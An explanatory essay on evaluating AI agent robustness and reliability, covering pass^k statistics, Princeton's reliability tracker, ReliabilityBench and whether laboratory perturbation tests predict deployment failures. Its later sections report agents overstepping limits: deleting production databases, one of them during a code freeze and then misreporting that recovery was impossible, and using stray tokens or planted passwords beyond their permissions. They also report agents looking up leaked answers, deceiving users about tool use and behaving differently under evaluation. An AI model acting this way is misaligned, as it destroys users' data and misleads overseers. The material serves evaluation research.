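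The usual estimate of pass^k is (*c*/*n*)^*k*, where *c* is the number of successes in *n* runs of a task. This estimate is too high on average because it can count the same run more than once. For example, four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 51%. But if the tester draws three different runs from those five at random, all three are successes in only 4 of the 10 possible draws, or 40%. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) uses random draws for a related measure, Worst@k, which is the lowest of *k* scores for a case, averaged over cases. When scores are only pass or fail, Worst@k and pass^k are equal.

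pass^k is unstable on small benchmarks. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests agents on 119 Chinese chess positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 22.1% of single attempts and had a pass^3 of 5.9%. On random sets of ten positions, its pass^3 was zero about half the time. With few tasks it is more informative to report the shares that the agent always, sometimes and never solves. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) does this for agents that diagnose the causes of failures. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once in three passes by only 2 to 7 points, but the share solved inconsistently fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

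All these figures measure consistency when nothing has changed, so they can supplement a robustness result but can't replace it. Yet *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ²-bench in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate and calls the result "robustness". By that definition, an agent that always passes the same 60% of tasks has perfect robustness, even if a new date format would make it fail all of them.

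### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measure robustness with three success ratios, each capped at 1:

*R* = min(*P*/*C*, 1)

The three ratios cover faults, changes to the environment and rewordings of the prompt. The experiment used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web, open files and run code.

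For the prompt ratio, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a person typing quickly, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. On τ-bench, the simulated customer was also told to keep up this style in later messages. The rewrites did not always preserve a task's difficulty. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one of its rewordings asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. The only filter described removes formatting debris and very short texts, so it would not catch this problem.

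For the environment ratio on τ-bench, fields were renamed (`flight_number` became `flightNumber`), times were changed from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and each reply was wrapped in an extra layer. The tools' arguments were also renamed, and a program translated the agent's calls back before they ran. On GAIA, the questions were edited as well as the tool outputs, for example by adding "Please" and "Thank you" to the questions. The GAIA environment ratio therefore partly measures robustness to rewording.

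The fault test was milder than it appears from its setting, which starts a fault on 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, the injector then retries up to three times by itself, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent receives a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would receive a fault in about one run in five.

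Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the ratios for 15 agents, each built on a different model or model setting:

| Ratio | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prompt | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Eight of the 15 agents had a fault ratio of 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle real technical failures gracefully but remain sensitive to superficial rewording. The claim about rewording is better supported, because the prompt ratio was the lowest of the three for 13 of the 15 agents. The claim about technical failures is based on a test in which most runs probably contained no visible fault.

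Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest this is because a reworded airline request still leads to a small set of valid tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search. Robustness was not clearly related to the difficulty of GAIA's questions.

Their main finding is that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability, which they define as the average of robustness, consistency between runs and how well the agent predicts its own success. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast arises because the fault and environment ratios were already near their maximum for weak models, so a third of the reliability score had little room to improve.

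The tracker also describes an audit of the GAIA scaffold, which had let agents open a file containing the correct answer. Some agents also found copies of the answers online. The team blocked both for the final version. Such leaks inflate robustness scores as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up the answer doesn't need to understand the reworded question.

### What a cap at 1 does to a noisy ratio

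The cap is there because nobody expects a harmful change to improve an agent. But measured success rates vary by chance, and the cap removes this variation in only one direction.

Suppose a perturbation has no effect on agent B, whose true success rate is 60%. In one test it scores 57% on the perturbed tasks, for a ratio of 0.95, and in another it scores 63%, for a ratio of 1.05. The two ratios average 1.00, which is correct. Capping the ratio at 1 lowers the second to 1.00 and the average to 0.975, so the agent appears to lose 2.5% of its successes even though the perturbation has no effect. More generally, if the ratio has a standard deviation of *s*, an unaffected agent will have an average capped ratio of about 1 − 0.4*s*.

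The bias is largest for weak agents because chance matters more when the clean score in the denominator is small. Two results pages in Princeton University's tracker, *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2*, provide the data to estimate its size on τ-bench. The scores match 16 and 47 successes, respectively, in 78 clean runs, which suggests three runs of each task, though the paper describes five. Given the published consistency between runs, the capped ratio under a harmless change would average about 0.91 for Claude 3 Haiku and about 0.97 for GPT-5.2.

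Those are averages over many hypothetical tests. In the actual test, Claude 3 Haiku completed 20.5% of the tasks and got a lucky robustness score of 0.98, while GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% and got 0.92. GPT-5.2's prompt ratio of 0.872 corresponds to 41 successes instead of 47. The three ratios also have the same clean score as their denominator, so a few lucky clean runs would lower all of them.

Reporting the difference or the uncapped ratio with its interval avoids the bias. If a dashboard needs a scale that ends at 1, its designers can cap the displayed value after any averaging.

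Limits of this kind can also hide mistakes. An earlier version of the Princeton consistency score used a formula that overstated the variance by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs per task. An agent that passed four runs out of five should have scored 0.36 for that task, but the formula gave −0.25, which the code raised to 0. Every task with both passes and failures therefore scored 0. The team didn't see the negative numbers, which would have revealed the error, and four outside readers noticed it instead.

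### ReliabilityBench and its reliability surface

Gupta combines repeated runs, perturbations and faults in one function, the reliability surface:

R(*k*, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^*k*, with perturbations of intensity ε and faults of intensity λ

R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary clean success rate. The other values show how success falls as the tester requires more consecutive successes, changes the wording more heavily or injects faults more often. Combinations are worth testing because an agent that handles a reworded request and a timeout separately may still fail when they occur together.

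The experiment has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris. Gupta ran two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures. With 20 tasks, two scaffolds, three levels of ε, two of λ and two runs per setting, there were 20 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 480 runs per model. A separate test of individual faults added 320 runs, for a total of 1,280.

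In the main result, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) at ε = 0 to 88.1% (141 of 160) at ε = 0.2. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about 3 to 14 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the runs cover only 20 tasks, with eight runs of each task at each level, so if rewording made just two tasks impossible, that could account for all 14 lost successes. In addition, half of the runs at ε = 0, which was meant to be the clean baseline, had injected faults.

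Several of Gupta's other conclusions depend on very few runs:

| Claim | Successes behind it |
|---|---|
| ReAct holds up better than Reflexion at ε = 0.2 | 72 of 80 against 69 of 80 |
| Rate limits do the most damage | 75 of 80, against 77 of 80 for mixed faults |
| Mixed faults partly cancel each other out | 77 of 80 for the mix, against 79, 75 and 78 for timeouts, rate limits and partial replies |
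| ReAct recovers better from faults | 38 of 47 faults against 35 of 52 |

The third claim is inconsistent with its own numbers, because 77 is almost exactly the average of 79, 75 and 78. The fault test has no fault-free condition, so it can't show whether timeouts did any harm. The difference in recovery is the most interesting of the four, but its p-value would be about 0.12 even if the faults were independent.

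Gupta also claims that faults cause a steeper decline than perturbations, but the reported losses are 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion whether λ or ε rises from 0 to 0.2. Either this is a coincidence or the same figures appear twice under different names. Gupta further claims that a single-run success rate overestimates reliability by 20–40%. In the results for individual domains, the largest gap is between 87.5% for one run and 75.0% for two, an overestimate of 17%. Neither percentage is possible with the five tasks per domain that Gupta describes.

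The scale for ε is a deeper problem because Gupta defines ε as a sum of weights, one for each kind of rewording applied, but never gives the weights. Reordering constraints is a medium perturbation in the definition but a light one in the experiment. So ε = 0.2 doesn't mean twice as much change as ε = 0.1, and another tester couldn't reproduce either level from the formula. The fault intensity λ is better defined, since λ = 0.2 means that about 17.5% of tool calls fail.

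Gupta reduces the surface to a single number, its volume, which is the integral of R over *k*, ε and λ. Doubling the weights would stretch the ε axis and change the volume even if the agents stayed the same. The integral also runs to ε = 1 and λ = 1, but the experiment stopped at 0.2. Gupta doesn't explain how six points at a single value of *k* gave volumes of 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. Rewording did lower success on these 20 tasks, but the exact amount is uncertain.

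### One combined score or several

A combined score gives people a single number to use when they have to choose an agent or approve a release. Anyone who decides from a table of results is weighting the rows anyway. Writing the weights down beforehand lets others check them and stops a developer from reporting whichever measure looks best.

A combined score can also be read as an expected success rate if each condition is weighted by its share of real requests. Suppose 60% of requests resemble the clean tasks, 30% the reworded ones, 9.9% have the new date format and 0.1% meet a false success message. Agent A's expected success rate is then about 88% and B's about 57%. Among the perturbed conditions alone, B would overtake A only if false success messages made up more than 87% of the cases, so the worst-type comparison, where B leads, would be a poor guide to choosing between the agents for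 this mix of requests.

Without usage data, the choice of weights is subjective. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this about their own score, which averages three components equally. Their consistency component lowers an agent's score for reaching the right result by different routes, which matters to an auditor but hardly at all to Ana Sousa. Few airlines would choose the agent with the highest overall reliability on the tracker, which completes 74.6% of tasks, over the third-place agent, which completes 80.0% and has a composite score only 0.02 lower.

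A more serious objection is that averages hide rare, severe failures. Suppose agent C fails 20 of 1,000 date changes and leaves the reservation unchanged each time, while agent D fails 10 but cancels the passenger's reservation in five of them. D has the better success rate, but the airline would be right to prefer C.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would still get an excellent average. But their separate safety score is also built from averages. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations, as judged by a language model. GPT-5.2 scores 0.97 on τ-bench, although about 5% of its runs broke a rule and the violations had an average severity of 0.625, on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1. An average above 0.5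 means that at least one violation was in the highest category, which a reader couldn't tell from the 0.97 alone.

The sensible compromise is to report an average weighted by real usage alongside a count of severe failures, which a success rate cannot offset, however high it is. For example, the airline could reject any agent that cancels a reservation without being asked, however well it does otherwise.

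### A reporting table

Researchers at Princeton University wrote in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, that benchmarks focus almost exclusively on accuracy. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) recommends reporting cost, robustness under variability and safety violations together with success. The table below does this with invented numbers for agent A on 200 airline tasks.

| Condition | Runs per task | Success | Paired drop (95% interval) | Severe failures | Cost per completed task | Variants rejected |
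|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 90% | – | 0 of 1,800 | $0.22 | – |
| Reworded request | 5 | 86% | 4 points (2 to 6) | 0 of 1,000 | $0.24 | 6% |
| New date format | 5 | 85% | 5 points (3 to 7) | 3 of 1,000 | $0.26 | 3% |
| False success message (worst type) | 5 | 45% | 45 points (38 to 52) | 12 of 1,000 | $0.69 | 20% |
| All perturbations, equal weights | 15 | 72% | 18 points (15 to 21) | 15 of 3,000 | $0.34 | 10% |

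The tester measures each drop against the clean baseline for the same task, resamples whole tasks to calculate the confidence intervals, and runs the clean baseline extra times. Readers who prefer ratios can calculate them from the success column, and an airline with its own usage data can replace the equal weights in the last row.

Cost per completed task is the total cost of the runs divided by the number of successes, so it rises when the agent fails more often or works longer. AgentPerturb's extra token use, for example, would raise it even on tasks the agent still completes. A severe failure is a run that cancels a reservation or changes the wrong one, and the airline has to set that definition before the first run.

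The last column is the share of generated variants that the validity checks rejected. For false success messages, most rejections would be cases in which the agent could not have discovered that the message was false. A share of 0% probably means that the tester did not check validity. A high share means that the result depends heavily on the checks, so the tester should publish the rejected variants with the accepted ones.

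## Whether laboratory perturbation tests predict failures in deployment

An airline would choose an agent by its robustness score only if agents with better scores later failed fewer passengers. How well a score predicts a later outcome is called its predictive validity.

### What proof would look like

A study could establish predictive validity for a perturbation test in five steps.

1. Score several agents on a fixed set of perturbations and faults, and record a predicted failure rate for each.
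2. Deploy the agents and assign customers to them at random, so that no agent gets an easier mix of requests.
3. Have people who don't know the laboratory scores record each failure in the field and label its cause.
4. Correlate the predicted and observed failure rates, using only failures that nobody used to design the tests. Otherwise a test built from last spring's incidents would get credit for "predicting" them.
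5. Check that the prediction beats a simpler one, such as the agents' clean success rates.

It would take many agents. If ten agents gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89.

No published study appears to have tested whether laboratory perturbation tests predict failures in deployment. The nearest is an OpenAI study of misbehaviour in chat, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they applied the same grading to real traffic and compared the rates.

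Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is to be expected, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others and any sensible forecast would reflect that. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, but it did better on the rates that changed. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before got the direction right only 54% of the time on the same categories. Perturbation tests may have the same weakness if their designers select edits for the damage they do.

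The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and production. Such differences may matter more for agents, which depend on their environment much more than chat models do. The forecasts also covered single replies, not completed tasks.

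Ordinary benchmark scores agree with users' opinions in some cases but not others. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in users' ratings of a coding agent with changes in scores on seven benchmarks. The correlation was 0.66 for the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, but −0.11 for the change from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on only seven benchmarks.

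### Perturbations taken from bug reports

*AgentRobustBench* links each of its 22 types of perturbation to at least one bug report in a public repository of agent software or to a peer-reviewed study. Its developers applied the perturbations to 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks, which gave 3,522 perturbed samples, and tested 21 models.

| What changes | Example | Typical drop in accuracy |
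|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points |
| Set of available tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Information for choosing between tools | A misleading name or description | About 40 points |
| Execution of the first call | A timeout or a rate limit | About 30 points |

The models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, apart from OpenAI's older o4-mini, so the results say little about the strongest current agents.

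A test can also differ from the bug report cited for it. In one of the cited reports, a LangChain client with no time limit left the agent waiting forever for a slow tool. The benchmark's timeout test sends the model the message "Tool execution timed out" and checks whether it makes the right call on its next turn. An agent whose model scored perfectly on this test would still hang in the reported case, because no message would ever arrive. The benchmark also treats all its errors as temporary, including a refused login. A model gets full credit for calling the correct tool again and none for giving up, though in deployment a refused login often needs a person to fix it.

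The developers then used domain randomisation, a technique from robotics that trains a model on varied conditions. For example, a robot trained in simulators with many levels of friction is less likely to fail on a real floor. The developers retrained a small tool-using model with 3 billion parameters, replacing its clean examples with perturbed ones of the first three kinds in the table. Its accuracy stayed at about 64% on clean tasks and rose from 40.4% to 46.3% on perturbed ones.

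Although the training included no runtime errors, the drop they caused shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points. The developers attribute this to a greater willingness to retry, and the logs are consistent with that explanation. Across six kinds of error, failures in which the model made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 460. Robustness to one kind of change can therefore carry over to another, but whether the gain would survive deployment is untested, because the "real" side of the comparison is the perturbed benchmark.

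A bug report shows that a fault has occurred at least once, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many runs went well. Ten reports of a renamed argument could come from a thousand runs or ten million. Most people who hit a problem never report it, and maintainers often merge duplicates. A crash is also much more likely to produce a report than a false success message that nobody notices. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 397 failures from the research literature with 1,196 from GitHub, and attributes the differences to what each source makes visible, not to how common the failures are. The same caution applies to the fault mix that Iannillo and colleagues derived from repository discussions.

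### Weighting by how often a condition occurs

The weighted average from the discussion of automated search becomes a forecast if the airline takes each condition's share of conversations, w(*c*), from its own logs and the agent's failure rate under it, p(*c*), from the laboratory:

predicted failure rate = Σ w(*c*) · p(*c*)

The shares have to add up to 1, so conversations without any fault get a row, and so would a common combination of two faults. With invented numbers:

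| Condition | Share of conversations | Failure rate in the laboratory | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 77% | 4% | 3.08 points |
| A rate limit on one call | 20% | 5% | 1.00 point |
| A false success message | 2% | 50% | 1.00 point |
| Reservation system down throughout | 1% | 10% | 0.10 points |
| Total | 100% | | 5.18% |

The rate limit and the false success message each contribute one failure per 100 conversations, although the agent fails ten times as often on one as on the other. An unweighted average of the failure rates for the three faults would be 21.7%, about four times the forecast.

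Although the two faults contribute equally to the failure rate, eliminating false success messages would lower it more. The agent fails 4% of the time without either fault, so eliminating rate limits would lower the overall rate by 0.2 × (5 − 4) = 0.2 percentage points, while eliminating false success messages would lower it by 0.02 × (50 − 4) = 0.92 points.

The rate limit, the more common fault, also needs more testing. With 200 laboratory runs each, the standard error of the failure rate is 1.5 percentage points for the rate limit and 3.5 for the false success message. After weighting, these become 0.31 and 0.07 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from the rate limit, even though it looks harmless.

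The frequencies are uncertain too. A log records every rate limit, but the airline would have to compare success messages with the database to count the false ones. Frequencies also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, in most categories, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next, though updates during the deployments complicate the comparison. A condition that nobody has thought of has no row in the table, so its weight in the formula is zero.

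### Ranking agents by how well their results carry over

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that leaderboards should reward results that carry over to new conditions instead of ranking agents by average score. For industrial maintenance agents, they propose three tests of whether a ranking holds up. The mildest uses tasks set aside from the same benchmark. Another checks whether a ranking based on one type of equipment, such as chillers, holds for a different type, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest perturbs the tasks by rewording them, renaming equipment, shifting time windows and adding irrelevant details.

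Their proposed score for an agent configuration *c* is

PV(*c*) = α · mean score − β · spread of its rank across the tests − γ · spread of its scores across tasks

They leave the weights α, β and γ open and plan to choose the values that best match the rankings on the left-out equipment and the perturbed tasks. A fair check of the finished score would then need another dataset.

Their main evidence is a competition with 149 teams. The public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track, where the 95% interval ran from about −0.64 to 0.45. They commit to calling their position refuted if, for example, correlations of this kind reach 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. But they haven't run the experiment, and they say they have no data linking rankings to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often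 operators override the agent.

This scheme judges a ranking by how well it forecasts performance on perturbed tasks. A successful experiment would show that some scores predict performance on these tasks, but not whether that performance predicts anything about deployment.

### What a perturbation suite would have caught

One can also start from recorded failures and work back to tests. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes 147 incidents on a platform whose agents write, test and repair software. The team diagnosed each incident as it occurred and in most cases confirmed the cause by undoing the fix and seeing the failure return. The table gives a judgement on four of the best-documented cases.

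| Incident | Would a typical suite catch it? | A test that could |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made the same successful call 54 times in 11 minutes, until a person stopped it | Only by luck, since no tool failed | Long clean runs with a limit on repeated calls |
| Earlier runs left events in a log, so a test that expected one event found three | No | Two runs in a row without restoring the initial state |
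| A fault in two components led the platform to reopen five, and three of the others got worse | Only if the checker covers the whole project | A planted bug, with a check that working components still work |
| A check repeatedly rejected a framework's documented way of writing code | Unlikely | Several correct solutions, all of which the check must accept |

The second case is awkward for the method. Restoring the initial state before every run removes the very interference that caused this failure.

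In the fourth case, the fault was in the software around the agent. Shaikh and colleagues count twelve incidents in which the platform's own checks blocked correct work. In one, an agent used 107 turns without getting a change accepted, because a mistaken diagnosis had barred it from reading the file that contained the defect. Testing the model in a different scaffold would not reveal such a failure.

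These cases can't be used to calculate the percentage of incidents caught. Shaikh and colleagues decline to sort all 147 incidents by cause, because the people who diagnosed them would be assigning the categories after the fact. The record also covers only one platform and favours incidents that someone found interesting enough to write down.

Testers could also use other records to find faults they can add with little effort. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether ordinary restarts, replacements and shutdowns break agents that were otherwise running correctly. Chaos Monkey already injected similar faults into Netflix's servers.

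Testers can collect tasks from companies instead of collecting failures. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks built from the requirements of seven companies that use agents in their core business. The tasks keep the vague instructions, unstated constraints and scattered documents that benchmark designers usually tidy up. The best of 14 combinations of model and scaffold scored 64.41 out of 100. Average scores ranged from 30.0 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research.

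Perturbation tests that remove information from a request cover part of this difficulty, but not expertise that the company takes for granted, such as knowing which missing qualification rules out a job applicant. The agents also attempted the tasks in isolated test environments, so a low score is still a laboratory result, though from more realistic work, and not a record of failure in deployment.

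Many companies may not have the records that a proper study needs. Of 27 AI product companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

### The Replit deletion and limits on action

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr was building an application with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. He reported that the agent deleted the production database during a declared code freeze and then told him it could not be restored. Replit's rollback feature restored it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) discusses this incident alongside two from 2026. In one, a coding agent relied on an out-of-date record of what infrastructure existed when it ran a command that destroys infrastructure, and it deleted a production database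 and its automated snapshots. In the other, a coding agent encountered a credential mismatch, found a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held a production database and its backups.

Stale data and refused credentials are both standard faults to inject, so a perturbation test could have reproduced what triggered the two later cases. But the damage depended on what the agents were allowed to do. In a test environment without a stray token, the agent would have failed to finish its task instead of deleting a database, and a pass-or-fail checker would score both outcomes as 0.

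Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of such settings by giving small open models database tasks that contained hazards, including a change freeze, on nine database systems with default settings. The share of trials in which protected records were permanently lost ranged from 0% to 15% across systems and from 3.0% to 16.8% across models. In more than half of the trials with such losses, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy. In a separate experiment, scripts made the same kinds of mistake without a model, and the vendors' minimum backup procedures recovered all the lost protected records on the four systems tested. The harm caused by the same mistake can therefore depend on settings that a robustness score leaves out.

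Their laboratory test for misuse of stolen credentials did not provoke the misuse where they expected it. They planted an administrator's password and wrote one task to tempt agents into using it, but no agent found the password in 288 trials of that task. Agents did find and use it in 24 trials of other tasks, mostly to make changes that their own accounts didn't allow.

Most tests also include too few runs to reliably catch rare disasters. If an agent makes no wrongful deletions in 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With the 6,000 date changes a day in the earlier airline example, that would mean up to 18 wrongful deletions a day. Testing can't rule these out, but the airline can prevent them by removing the agent's permission to delete reservations.

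### How much to rely on laboratory results

Robustness rankings are unstable even within the laboratory. The relative losses that Xu and colleagues report for ten models have a rank correlation of only about 0.05 between two benchmarks, partly because the clean scores are noisy. The models' success rates under perturbation have a rank correlation of about 0.58, so they seem to carry over between benchmarks better than relative losses do. The scaffold also matters. In the study of rewritten code repositories, the model with the largest drop differed between combinations of benchmark and scaffold. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in one commercial scaffold and 53.45 in another.

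Simulated customers are another source of error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators on τ-bench and found that the simulators made agents look more successful than they were. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises a similar comparison on the retail tasks, where changing the simulator shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Because perturbations make tasks harder, an error that varies with difficulty may distort the measured drop in robustness, whereas a constant error would cancel out.

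Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell evaluations from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Results about a specific mechanism deserve more confidence. If a scaffold repeats a timed-out write and the database accepts duplicates, passengers will pay twice whenever a reply gets lost, regardless of which benchmark revealed the problem. An agent that never reads a reservation back in 30 laboratory runs probably won't start doing so in production with the same prompt and tools. These predictions don't depend on how agents rank, and the airline can check them in its logs.

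Testers can also improve the environment. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tool replies for coding agents, and a second model tried to tell the imitations from real runs. The imitations passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons when the first model had only basic information, and in 49.5% when it had the original run, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to live services. A rate of 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

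An airline that runs chaos experiments already has most of what it needs for a small test of whether staging results predict production results. It measures the agent's success under the same fault in staging and then in production, so it can record the staging figure as a forecast and check it against the production figure. In the earlier invented example, the agent handled lost replies correctly in 94% of staging runs and 93.5% of real conversations. One match is weak evidence, but repeating the comparison for twenty faults would show whether staging results can be trusted, and for which kinds of fault.
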